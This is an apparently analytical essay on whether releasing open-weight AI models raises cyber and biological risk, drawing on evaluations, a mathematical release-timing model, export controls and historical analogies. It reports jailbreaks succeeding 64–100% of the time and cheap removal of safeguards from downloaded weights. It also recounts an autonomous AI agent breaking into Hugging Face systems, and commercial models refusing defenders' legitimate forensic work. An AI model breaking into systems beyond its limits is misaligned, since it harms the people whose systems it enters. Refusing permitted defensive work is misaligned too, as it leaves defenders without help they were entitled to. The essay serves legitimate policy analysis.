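Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous others could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes fine-tuning private copies to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. Even then, the copies did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the "High" level at which the company's policy calls for stronger safeguards. Gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capability available from open models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that another open model already scored about as well on most of the biology tests.

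This is a good way to test a release because it measures what a determined attacker could get from the weights and estimates marginal risk by comparing the model with available substitutes. However, OpenAI was evaluating its own product and chose how large an increase would matter. This method can also miss the combined effect of many small increases. If ten successive releases each raised the best openly available capability by 5%, none would look important, but together they would raise it by 63%.

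By September 2026, it was no longer possible to argue that releasing model weights adds only a little to what hackers can do. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic report that Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3 can build complete cyberattack tools on its own, as Anthropic's Mythos Preview could five months earlier. Anthropic had at first given Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Fasano and colleagues conclude that GLM-5.3 significantly increases malicious actors' ability to hack, but acknowledge that it can also help defenders.

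In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attempts failed against Anthropic's protected models. These results are weak evidence of hacking skill, and the gap partly reflects the difference between releasing a model's weights and hosting it. CAISI noted in its review of the earlier GLM-5.2 that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust they are. Better refusals would have deterred casual misuse, but they could not have given Z.ai the control that Anthropic has over a hosted model.

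Baptista and Chen reported that, as precautions, Z.ai gave selected partners early access, trained the model to reject malicious tasks, and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Only the training carries over when others download the weights. The two-week delay before publication resembles warning a software developer about a flaw before publishing it. But two weeks is much shorter than the five months between Mythos Preview and Anthropic's report on GLM-5.3, and few large organizations could search and repair all their software in two weeks.

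Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in the conclusion that closed models are safer. But CAISI had also described GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model, and the testing company Irregular reached a similar view. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Irregular's test of 13 simulated attacks, each with several dependent stages. GLM-5.3 refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Closed models had begun a similar progression with GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

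Irregular also tested whether the model could find flaws that testers had planted in open-source programs. Code memorized from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that has memorized the original program can spot what changed, but this doesn't help it find flaws that were already in the original. Closed models also rely on memorized code, so the tests may still be valid for comparing models, but the scores probably overstate what any of them can do against unfamiliar software.

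### Harm observed so far

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), guided by more than 100 experts, separates what models can do in tests from what has happened in practice. It found growing evidence by February 2026 that criminals and groups associated with governments use AI in real cyberattacks. It also found well-documented cases of AI being used for scams, fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images, but little systematic data on how common or serious these cases are.

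Much of the evidence on cyberattacks comes from AI companies' security analyses. These companies can detect abuse only of the models they host, so recorded misuse will lean toward closed models even if criminals prefer open ones. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) reports that people have fine-tuned numerous open-weight models for harmful tasks or to disable their safeguards. This shows that there is demand for such models, but not how many victims they have had. Casper and colleagues say it is still unclear how much risk open models add relative to closed ones.

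The release of GLM-5.3's weights was closer to a test. In early October, more than a month after the release, the AI researcher and blogger Nathan Lambert argued that there was little public evidence of much change. Lambert added that if Mythos Preview's weights had leaked in April, security incidents would have grown faster, but risk would not have jumped suddenly. Later that month, there was a rush of disclosures of critical flaws, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the earlier view but was "nervous about it", and doubted that "fine" was the right word for a period of expensive, forced repairs.

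At least one of the October flaws led to a serious intrusion. According to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026), an attacker with suspected links to China used an AI-assisted set of exploits to take full control of 25 servers. AI contributed to this harm, but "AI-assisted" could refer to an open or closed model. Attributing the harm to open weights would require knowing which model the attacker used and what the attacker could have done without it.

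The rush of disclosures is even harder to interpret. Defenders who search their own software with AI also produce disclosures, and each one that leads to a patch makes that software safer, so the count rises whether attackers or defenders are gaining. Several closed models that are good at hacking were also on sale by then, so a simple comparison of the months before and after GLM-5.3's release would not separate the effect of the open weights from the effects of those models. A better study would compare kinds of software that GLM-5.3 can attack with kinds that it can't, and would count successful intrusions.

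Before Anthropic's report appeared, Joshua Saxe, who writes about AI and security, made the case for openness in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026). He argues that skilled attackers can already break into any organization they choose, and that defenders outnumber attackers and have more computing power. Attackers have had AI tools for deceiving people for several years without transforming their operations. Saxe also expects attackers to avoid closed models, where specialist teams would detect and block them.

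That last claim weakens part of the argument. If monitoring keeps attackers away from closed models, they are poor substitutes for open ones, so releasing weights adds more to what attackers can do. Saxe would reply that open models only a few months behind are already available. That reply is persuasive for a release that matches existing open models, but much less so for one that far surpasses them, as GLM-5.3 did.

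Even a strong exploit is only part of an attack. Lambert notes that Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from a visitor using Firefox. An attacker would still have to bring victims to the page and profit from the files without getting caught. This is a reason to expect fewer successful crimes than the test scores suggest, though models that can carry out longer plans will weaken this protection.

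The studies of software flaws suggest that releasing a model much better at finding flaws would bring attacks forward and let more people carry them out. The extra attacks should then decline as organizations install patches, and should mostly hit those that are slow to do so. Mitra and Ransbotham's result suggests that the danger is greatest when defenders already have too many flaws to deal with. October 2026 was such a period, and Lambert cites reporting that emergency security teams were strained. On this evidence, giving defenders early access does more good if it lasts long enough for patches to reach users, and the eventual harm depends as much on patching as on the model.

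Biological attacks would be rare with or without open weights, so several years without one would be only weak evidence that a release was safe. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to develop biological weapons. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models it used for comparison. These findings about capability and safeguards don't show that any attack has become easier in practice, since materials and laboratory skill are still hard to obtain.

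## Whom release helps and whom withholding delays

Published weights reach attackers and defenders on the same day. If the developer kept the model closed, some attackers and defenders would get similar capabilities much sooner than others. A state agency might steal the weights or train a similar model, while a small hospital might wait years for a product it can use. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models the release decision mathematically using these waiting times.

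### Three groups and four policies

Commey starts with a developer that already has an AI model useful for both attack and defense. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organized criminals, have the resources to look for substitutes. Opportunistic misusers do harm when it takes little money or effort, so their number grows as public access improves. Dispersed defenders are the many software maintainers and organizations that protect computer systems, often with small budgets.

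The developer has four options. It can control access by hosting the model or admitting only approved users. It can give selected defenders the model early and release the weights to everyone else later (a defender-first window). It can publish the weights at once with safeguards, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests. Or it can publish them with minimal restrictions.

If the developer withholds the weights, each group finds an adequate substitute at a random time, through routes such as theft, distillation, independent development, access bought through intermediaries, or another developer's open release. Commey gives each group a constant yearly rate of success, λ, so the chance that it is still waiting after t years is e^(−λt) and its average wait is 1/λ years. When a group has several independent routes, its λ is the sum of their rates.

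A release makes a difference at time t only if the group would otherwise still have been waiting. If q is how useful the AI model is to the group, the release therefore adds

q × e^(−λt)

Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 per year for sophisticated adversaries, an average wait of about 13 months, and 0.70 per year for defenders, an average wait of about 17 months. Over one year, release adds 0.39q for adversaries and 0.50q for defenders. Opportunists have few other routes, so their rate is close to zero and release adds nearly all of q.

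On these numbers, withholding delays defenders more than the adversaries it is meant to stop, which is the strongest point in favor of release. But Commey chose the rates to illustrate the argument, and nobody has measured them. The result also assumes that the AI model is equally useful to both groups, whereas the baseline sets q at 1.10 for adversaries and 0.95 for defenders. With those values, release adds slightly more to adversaries after six months (0.68 against 0.67) but slightly more to defenders after a year (0.47 against 0.43). The order switches at about seven months.

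The baseline rate for defenders fits a model like Mythos Preview, which Anthropic at first gave only to selected defenders, better than one on general sale. A company that can buy a hosted frontier model today does not wait 17 months for one. Commey works through the opposite case, in which defenders find substitutes at a rate of 1.5 and adversaries at 0.2. Release then adds 0.82q to adversaries and 0.22q to defenders over a year.

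### When a comparable open model is months away

Leading open models trail closed ones by roughly four to seven months, and anyone can download them. Under Commey's rule for adding routes, a comparable open model that arrives after four months on average adds three a year to every group's rate. One that arrives after seven months on average adds 1.7 a year.

| What release adds | No comparable open model | One arrives after 7 months on average | One arrives after 4 months on average |
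|---|---|---|---|
| **After three months** | | | |
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.79q | 0.51q | 0.37q |
| Defenders | 0.84q | 0.55q | 0.40q |
| Opportunists | about q | 0.65q | 0.47q |
| **After one year** | | | |
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.39q | 0.07q | 0.02q |
| Defenders | 0.50q | 0.09q | 0.02q |
| Opportunists | about q | 0.18q | 0.05q |

The prospect of another open model shrinks every group's gain from release by the same proportion. If the average wait for that model is four months, only a twentieth of the one-year effect remains. The argument that others will publish anyway therefore weakens the case for release as much as the case against it. The release still matters for a few months, which can be important if many software flaws are unpatched.

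Opportunists keep the largest gain in every column, although their q is probably smaller than the other groups' because they have less skill and equipment. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run Kimi K3, so most opportunists would have to use a hosting company.

### The point at which release beats control

Commey also asks how quickly adversaries must find substitutes before release does less harm than control. Commey discounts future harms and benefits at a rate ρ of 0.35 a year, which halves their weight about every two years. Under control, adversaries have a substitute during a share λ/(λ + ρ) of this discounted future, which is 73% at the baseline rate, compared with 67% for defenders.

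In a simplified version of the calculation, release beats control when

λ / (λ + ρ) > θ

θ is the net loss from release, assuming adversaries would never find a substitute, divided by the total harm they would do if they had the capability from the start.

As an invented example, suppose adversaries would do 100 units of harm, and the other effects of release, such as stronger defense and wider access minus opportunistic misuse and irreversible damage, have a net benefit of 40. Release would then do a net harm of 60 if adversaries could find no substitute, so θ is 0.6. Release is better if adversaries find substitutes at a rate above 0.53 a year, an average wait of about 23 months. If the other effects are worth only 20, θ is 0.8 and the rate has to exceed 1.4 a year, an average wait of under nine months. At Commey's baseline rate of 0.95, release would be better in the first case and control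 in the second.

There may be no such point. If opportunistic misuse and irreversible damage outweigh the other benefits, withholding is better even when every sophisticated adversary already has the capability. Release is better even when none of them has it if the benefits exceed 100.

The calculation raises the adversaries' rate and holds everyone else's fixed, so it fits private routes such as theft and distillation. An open release by a rival developer also reaches defenders, so they lose less when the first developer withholds.

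### A head start for defenders

A defender-first window, like advance warning of a software flaw, works only if the chosen defenders finish deploying their protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at a yearly rate μ and the window lasts τ years, the chance of success is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where λ is the adversaries' rate. Commey's baseline μ is 2.5, which means that defenders take about five months on average. A window of two weeks, the length Z.ai allowed before publishing GLM-5.3, then succeeds 9% of the time. A five-month window succeeds 55% of the time, and even an unlimited one only 72%, because adversaries sometimes get there first. If a rival's open model is also likely to arrive after four months on average, the five-month window succeeds 36% of the time.

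Faster deployment can do more than a longer window. If μ were 5 instead of 2.5, the chance of success in five months would rise from 55% to 77%. This is a reason to pay for patches and for staff who can install them. In July 2026, the White House announced a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle to verify flaws found with AI and route them to the government and infrastructure operators who must fix them. Commey notes that Gold Eagle has reported no results on how quickly the flaws get fixed.

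The selected defenders also cover only part of what needs protection. In Commey's baseline, they have a bit less than half the reach of a public release. The best window in that baseline is 1.72 years, but this is close to the two-year maximum Commey allowed, and Commey warns against reading it as a recommendation.

### How much the assumptions decide

At Commey's baseline, the defender-first window narrowly beat safeguarded release, with controlled access third and minimally restricted release last. Commey varied 13 of the inputs across 2,048 combinations. Safeguarded release was best in 44% of them, the defender-first window in 31%, controlled access in 18% and minimally restricted release in 7%. These shares depend on the ranges Commey chose and are not probabilities. With wider ranges, safeguarded release and controlled access nearly tied, at 33% and 32%.

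Commey's ranking of safeguarded release above controlled access depends on an assumption about everyday benefits such as privacy, competition and local control. Commey values these at 0.34 a year for safeguarded weights and only 0.08 for controlled access. Over the discounted future, the difference is worth 0.74 units of welfare, while safeguarded release comes out only 0.35 ahead overall. If hosted access brought the same everyday benefits, controlled access would be ahead by about 0.40 at the baseline. Whether hosted access can bring them depends on its price, privacy and reliability, and has little to do with attackers.

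Commey also treats the three groups as independent, so there are periods when adversaries have found a substitute and defenders have not. A rival's open release would give both groups a substitute at the same time. If such releases are the main way groups get substitutes, the comparison of policies exaggerates the harm of withholding. The table above still holds because it treats each group separately.

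The calculation assumes the AI model is already built, so it ignores how release affects the incentive to build the next one. It also ignores what competing developers learn from the weights. It treats access as all or nothing, although a substitute may be good at finding flaws and bad at carrying out an attack. It divides attackers into only two groups, which is too few. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes describing attackers by technical skill, prior knowledge, organization, infrastructure, money and time horizon. A group with little money but plenty of time can wait for the next open model, while a well-funded group in a hurry may buy or steal a model.

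Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long each group takes to find a substitute and how many attackers only a public release would enable. The calculation is therefore most useful for identifying what supporters of different policies must believe.

### The case for publishing now

The signatories of the July open letter support broad access because defenders need models comparable to those attackers already use. In Commey's terms, they believe defenders have the slower routes. An incident that month gives them some support. An autonomous AI agent broke into some systems at Hugging Face, which hosts open models, and the company's security team needed to analyze more than 17,000 of the attacker's recorded actions. According to Commey, the team first tried commercial models, which refused because their safeguards treated the real attack commands as offensive material.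 The team finished the work with GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the evidence in house.

The agent came from a closed developer, OpenAI, whose investigation found that the main driver was an internal research model running with reduced safeguards. The case shows that a hosting company's controls can block defenders during an emergency, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens. Commey suggests two remedies that don't require releasing weights. Critical organizations could keep an approved private copy of a model, or developers could offer verified responders an emergency mode with fewer refusals.

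Just Security published a different argument for American open weights. Most governments, universities and start-ups can't afford to build a frontier model or to depend entirely on expensive closed ones, so they will build on open models from somewhere. If the United States shut down its own open developers, these users would turn to Chinese models, and China's progress would probably not slow. The argument is persuasive against restricting only American developers, but it does not show that any particular American release is safe, and Ergo and Mistral's models already serve some of these users.

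The policy analyst Dean Ball argues against open weights, calling them "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in frontier models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that this misunderstands how markets create value and recommends keeping a mix of open and closed models. The evidence on forced sharing does not fully support either position, because past seizures did not reduce invention but were not repeated every few months.

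### Safeguards that anyone can remove

In Commey's calculations, publishing weights with safeguards comes out best more often than any other policy. Sophisticated users can remove the safeguards, but casual ones may not bother. Commey assumes that the safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and make the AI model 13% less effective for defenders.

The 62% is probably too high for popular models, because one skilled person can remove the safeguards and upload the altered copy, and casual users then only have to download it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) adds that standard tests often fail to detect when ordinary fine-tuning accidentally weakens a model's safeguards. Safeguards are still worth including even if they deter far fewer people, because they take little effort to add. Training a model that never has the dangerous capability in a usable form may work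 better. Amodei cites research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on modular training as a promising way to make open models safer.

### Release after testing, or on a schedule

Several proposals would tie the timing of a model's release to what the model can do. Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations want the degree of openness to depend on demonstrated safety. They point out that one company can judge a model too dangerous to publish while another publishes a similar one after minimal evaluation. An essay in Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but argues that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels. Amodei similarly calls for mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models.

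A requirement to demonstrate safety is much harder to meet than a requirement to test. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that current tests can reveal a dangerous system but "cannot show that it is safe". If regulators accept only proof of safety, they may never approve a frontier release. If they accept tests that find no danger, a developer that tests badly will pass more easily. Regulators would do better to specify which attackers a test must imitate and what resources those attackers have, as Zhang recommends.

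American developers want Congress to exempt them from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. In *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (Manhattan Institute, 2026), Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer propose granting the exemption if the developers publish capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. They argue that businesses choose Chinese models partly because American releases are one-off and impossible to plan around.

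Releasing old models on a schedule of this kind would add little capability or misuse, because open Chinese models would already have passed a year-old American one. It would mainly help users who want American weights they can rely on. Releasing the current frontier model on a schedule would add much more capability and much more misuse.

Delaying a release helps only if someone uses the extra time. OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, 264 days after announcing it in 2019. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after opening hosted access, which left too little time for much patching.

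### Keeping the model on the developer's servers

The strongest argument for hosted access is that the developer can correct mistakes, for example by changing the safeguards when someone gets around them. Anthropic's experience suggests that a company can also give selected defenders a real head start. Commey's baseline assumes that controlled access lets through only 4% of the opportunistic misuse that minimally restricted weights would allow, but nobody has measured that share. The advantage of hosted access is largest for dangers that defenders can't patch, such as biological weapons, where Amodei expects attackers to move much faster than defenders.

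Control over a hosted model can also cut off legitimate users, as it did when the June export-control order led Anthropic to switch off Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 worldwide. Three days later, about 100 cybersecurity leaders asked the government to reverse the order, according to The Next Web. Anthropic argued that the capability was widely available elsewhere, including from GPT-5.5. The government lifted the restrictions after about three weeks (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*), though it had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

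This is the situation Commey worries about. For three weeks the order withheld the models from every defender who used them, while an adversary with another route lost nothing. Anyone with a downloaded model would have kept it. The episode supports keeping some capable open models available as a backup, which requires much less than publishing frontier models.

### American export controls

Governments can also try to slow the substitutes. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints. The clearest chokepoint is computing power. On November 19, 2026, a rule from BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, extended American controls to remote use of advanced chips. Data centers using these chips now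 need a license to supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The rule also requires licenses for exporting advanced chips to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, with exceptions for some American companies.

Amodei makes the strongest case for chip controls, arguing that China makes too few chips to build more powerful models than the United States without American ones. He presents the controls mainly as a way to keep an authoritarian government from gaining the lead, and expects them to help only indirectly against criminals. The controls don't affect weights that are already public, but in Commey's terms they lower the future rate at which everyone finds substitutes, including the defenders who rely on Chinese open models.

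Truth on the Market argues that governments should abandon export controls that fail to achieve their aims and have serious drawbacks. One drawback may be more open releases, since *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) lists the chip shortage as one reason Chinese start-ups publish weights.

Washington has also taken the narrower step of limiting government purchases of Chinese models, while companies have tried to block distillation (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). A license requirement for publishing weights in the United States would face a constitutional challenge because it is unclear whether weights count as speech. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system should include free-speech protections whether or not weights count as speech.

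### Chinese export controls

China's choices matter more for the substitutes, because its companies publish the strongest open models. On October 16, 2026, the government proposed controls on 23 AI technologies. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) quotes Chinese analysts who defend the controls as a way to prevent the loss of core technology. The commerce ministry also cited the risk that AI could write malicious software on its own.

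The magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026) reports that the draft would restrict a large model's core technology if training took at least 10^26 operations, if the model has at least two trillion parameters, or if it ranks among the world's ten best. Kimi K3 exceeds the size limit and DeepSeek V4 Pro ranks in the top ten, but both are exempt because their weights are already public. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, which also has over two trillion parameters, is not exempt because it is closed. The controls would not cover use through an app or programming interface.

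AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that open-source exports would get simplified licensing. This suggests that a company might need a license to publish a new model, though nobody would need one to share it afterwards. The article also cites Reuters' July report that officials had discussed restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

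Webster thinks Beijing can stop its companies from publishing weights but has so far judged the releases an acceptable risk. The releases bring Chinese companies attention and users, and put pressure on their American rivals' prices. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change Beijing's judgment, since the state already monitors its internet closely, but thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests plausibly could. Webster wrote this in August, before Z.ai published GLM-5.3.

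If Beijing stopped the releases, the best open models would come from developers like Amazon, whose Ergo is about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. The best open models would then trail the frontier by about six months instead of about three. By Commey's formula, the share of a frontier release's effect that remained after a year would rise from 2% to 14%. American developers would also have much more influence over which models the rest of the world could download.

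## How well the historical findings transfer to model weights

Commey's calculation depends on how quickly different groups find and use a new capability, and nobody has measured this for model weights. The historical studies measured how people responded to newly available books, mice and patents. Whether those results also hold for weights is a question of external validity.

### Reweighting an effect for new users

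Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, imagine a trial in Los Angeles whose result someone wants to apply to New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment works equally well for people of the same age in both cities, the solution is simple. Take the effect for each age group in Los Angeles and weight it by that group's share of New York's population:

effect in the new setting = Σ (effect on type z) × (share of type z in the new setting)

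Here z is a type of person, such as an age group, and Σ means the sum over all types.

In an invented example, a study finds that after books are opened up, scientists produce 5% more work if they already had another way to get the material and 40% more if they did not. The table applies these effects to two new settings. Hosted AI models are common in both, so most trained users already have another form of access. The second setting also includes people without training, whom the study did not cover.

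| Type of user | Effect of access | Share in the study | Share in setting A | Share in setting B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, with another route | +5% | 60% | 80% | 40% |
| Trained, without another route | +40% | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| Untrained | Never measured | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| **Average effect** | | **19%** | **12%** | **6% plus half of the unmeasured effect** |

The formula works for setting A, where the effect falls from 19% to 12% because fewer people lack a substitute. It fails for setting B, where the average effect also depends on how much access helps untrained people. The average is 6% if access does nothing for them and 56% if it doubles their output. An analyst who left them out would report 12% in either case.

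Statisticians call this an overlap violation. *Overlap Violations in External Validity* (Huang, 2024) shows that the error depends on how common the missing type is and how differently it responds. In setting B, the error is half the gap between the unmeasured effect and 12%.

Huang's example is a program in northern Uganda that gave young adults cash to start businesses or learn a trade. The grants raised recipients' vocational training by 337 hours. Reweighting the sample by age, gender, education and possessions to match the rest of the region cut that estimate to 207 hours. It also cut the estimated gain in earnings by about half, which made it indistinguishable from zero. Even these lower figures may be wrong, because everyone in the trial had written a grant application and passed a screening. Collecting more data on the participants can't show what cash would do for people who would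 never have applied.

The biologists who gained access to engineered mice already had laboratories, and the readers of the reprinted German books could follow advanced chemistry or mathematics in German. The historical studies include no group comparable to people who can't program but could ask an open-weight model to write a program or attack one.

Reweighting can also mislead when an analyst sorts people by the wrong characteristic. Pearl and Bareinboim give the example of a trial that recorded language skills instead of age. If New Yorkers learn languages younger than people in the trial's city, the difference in skills is irrelevant, and reweighting by it would introduce an error. In 1941 a poor university library was a good sign that a scientist couldn't get German books. A small budget is a weaker sign of lacking access today, because a scientist can rent a strong model cheaply. An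 analyst transferring the wartime result should therefore sort people by whether they lack a substitute, not by their institution's wealth.

### When the release supplies the skill

A model can do some of its user's work, which affects the reweighting formula as well as the size of the effect. Reweighting by skill assumes that a release doesn't change people's skills, but a capable model may let a beginner perform like someone with training. Pearl and Bareinboim show that when the treatment changes the characteristic used for weighting, the right weights are the shares after the treatment. For an open model, these would be the shares of people at each skill level once they have the model, which no historical study can supply.

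Interfaces add to this effect. Solaiman and colleagues note that a well-designed interface lets people without a technical background, including malicious people with little computer literacy, complete technical tasks.

But running a model in a business still takes other skills. *The AI Market Will Not Belong to Five Models* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) cites a survey of 1,410 developers by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData. Among teams adding AI to their products, 51% of those using open models had reached production, compared with 63% of those using closed ones. That share rose with company size from 54% to 73% for closed models, but only from 53% to 57% for open ones. Ramakrishnan, who runs an AI insurance business, explains that large companies can buy a closed model together with infrastructure, security and support, while the tools for running open models are incomplete. The teams chose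 their models, so some of the difference may come from the kinds of project they took on.

Knowledge still spreads only among people who have the skills and other resources to use it, but what they need has changed. Hacking happens on computers, so a model can replace much of the skill that used to limit who could do it. A novice can learn from a model how to grow a microorganism, but the model can't do the laboratory work. The slow spread of knowledge from the German chemical patents is therefore a better guide to biological misuse than to hacking.

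Commey's model allows for this with a separate delay between the release of weights and their effective use. Past cases suggest very different values for this delay. American chemists took most of a decade to master the German patents, while programmers' activity on GitHub rose within weeks of LLaMA's release.

### Six-month licenses and permanent copies

A developer can never withdraw published weights. The wartime licenses to reprint German books expired after six months, but nobody collected the books when a license ran out, and libraries kept them for decades. The print run was a more important limit than the license term. It was usually between 200 and 500 copies, whereas users can make as many copies of published weights as they like. If a book had turned out to be dangerous in 1943, the government could have refused further licenses, and only a few hundred copies would have been in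 circulation.

The ability to stop a program matters mainly for limiting harm when the program goes badly. The historical estimates come from programs that went well enough that nobody needed to stop them, so they provide little evidence about how much harm a program could do if it went badly and couldn't be stopped.

Hosted access can be withdrawn and restored, unlike access to published weights. The June export-control order cut off Anthropic's customers from two newly released models for about three weeks, as Sobhan reported. Because the customers chose neither the loss nor the return of access, economists could study the episode as an access shock, comparing companies that had started using the models with similar ones that had not. The results would show how much people depend on frontier capability over a few weeks, but would be less useful for predicting the effects of publishing weights.

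### A decade for books, months for models

The reprinted books gained readers slowly over a long period, whereas models are superseded within months. Biasi and Moser estimate that the books received 0.20 more citations a year in English than in other languages in 1947–48, and 0.41 more in 1969–70.

The quick response to LLaMA suggests that people don't need years to start using a model. But a model's use is unlikely to grow for decades, as the books' use did. The research, products and skills that people build with a model do last, and people can take much of that to the next model. The reprint program is therefore a better guide to a policy of publishing many models over several years than to a single release.

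The difference also creates a statistical problem. *Anchors Away* (2026), a paper on comparing medical treatments across separate trials, lists the assumption that a treatment has no versions with different effects. Publishing weights has many versions. One release may be a small model that runs on a laptop, and another may have trillions of parameters and need a data center. An average effect across the two would not describe the effect of either release.

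### Why a price cut can't predict a free release

Biasi and Moser's main result is that a 25% price cut went with a 67% increase in citations. Published weights cost nothing to download, so it is tempting to scale up the result from a 25% cut to a 100% cut. But this requires a rule for how demand responds to price, and one observed point fits many rules:

| Assumed rule | 25% cut | 90% cut | Free |
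|---|---|---|---|
| The first cut satisfies everyone who wants the book | +67% | +67% | +67% |
| Each percentage point of price cut adds the same number of citations | +67% | +241% | +268% |
| Each equal proportional cut multiplies citations by the same factor | +67% | About 61 times as many citations | No finite answer |

The prices of individual books help a little in estimating the effect of free access. If the straight line that Biasi and Moser fitted to them held down to a price of zero, citations would rise by about 420%. But none of the books became free. The largest price cut was 90%, for an 1881 catalog of fungi that fell from $2,000 to $200, and it would be unwise to base a prediction about AI on demand for that one book.

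Making a book free could also have different effects from making it very cheap. In the randomized trial of free physiology articles, downloads rose but citations did not, which suggests that people may take something free without intending to use it. But a free file requires no budget or approval, so it could reach people whom even a 90% discount would miss.

Publishing weights does not make a model free to use. As Amodei acknowledges in Anthropic's statement, users still pay for "the compute needed to run them". The relevant change is therefore from the price of a hosted closed model to the cost of running an open one.

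The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites a Mozilla report in which open models account for 20% of tokens but only 4% of revenue. Closed models therefore earn about six times as much per token. Ramakrishnan reports a similar gap in price per call between models of comparable capability. Closed models still process 80% of the tokens, whereas open models would process nearly all of them if price decided everything, as the steepest rule in the table implies. Many customers must therefore be paying for quality, convenience or support. The comparison is rough because people use the two kinds of model for different work.

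The Open Source Initiative reports that the cost of running open models fell by a factor of 6 to 50 in three years, so a study of cheap AI would have to separate the effect of a release from this trend. Book prices were much more stable before the reprint program, which made its effect easier to see.

### The open-source software analogy

The signatories of the July letter that Microsoft published draw instead on the history of open-source software. They write that it "demonstrated that transparency can be more secure than obscurity" and suggest that AI safety may depend on the same kind of openness. Software resembles model weights more than books do in that a program also performs tasks and costs almost nothing to copy.

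Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, accept part of the analogy with open-source software. Anyone can attack an open-weight model to look for weaknesses, and many testers will probably find more than a few would. But open-source software also lets people contribute repairs. Intel and AMD, for example, write the code that Linux needs for their chips and submit it to the main project, so every Linux user benefits. Model weights don't allow this. As Ramakrishnan puts it, "Nobody submits a patch to a weight file." An outsider can't read the billions of numbers and predict what a change will do, and developers rarely publish the training data that would help.

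Programmers can also fork open-source software, taking the code and developing it in a new direction, as Apple did to build the core of macOS. Nobel and colleagues argue that fine-tuning is a poor equivalent because it adjusts a model within limits set by its original training, and the user has to repeat the work when a better model appears. In these respects, a weight file is more like a finished program without its source code than like Linux.

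This criticism goes a little too far. Outsiders have compressed and merged open models, and the faster algorithm that university researchers first showed on GPT-2 spread widely. Some developers also publish more than the weights. According to Ramakrishnan, Nvidia released its Nemotron 3 Ultra model in June 2026 with the training data, the recipe and the environment it used for reinforcement learning. The Linux Foundation created the model's license, OpenMDW, because software licenses fitted models poorly. RedMonk reported that the foundation submitted a version for approval as an open-source license in August, but that objections to its definitions might prevent approval.

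Funding is a bigger difference. Artzi (2026) points out in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that volunteers and companies can improve software by contributing labor, while every new model requires expensive hardware and energy. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, adds that if the accusations of distillation are true, open developers are relying on training that closed developers paid for. Nobel and colleagues argue in *Untangling AI Openness* that a few powerful companies control most parts of an AI system, from computing power to data, opening some and closing others as it suits them. The history of Linux is therefore a poor guide to who will pay for the next open model, and the evidence on Bell and the German chemical firms is more relevant.

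Software history is more useful for predicting where profits go. Ramakrishnan argues that large companies still formed despite open software, but their profits moved to neighboring products. Google gives away the core of Android, for example, and earns money from search and its app store. Bell similarly moved its research toward the business it still controlled. Ramakrishnan expects open weights to broaden who runs models more than who develops them.

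Outsiders find it hard to improve an open model's general abilities but easy to make narrow changes, including harmful ones. Nobel and colleagues note that a determined person can remove a model's safeguards for less than $200. Open weights may therefore bring less of the shared repair that made open-source software secure, while still allowing much of the misuse.

### Growth or diversion

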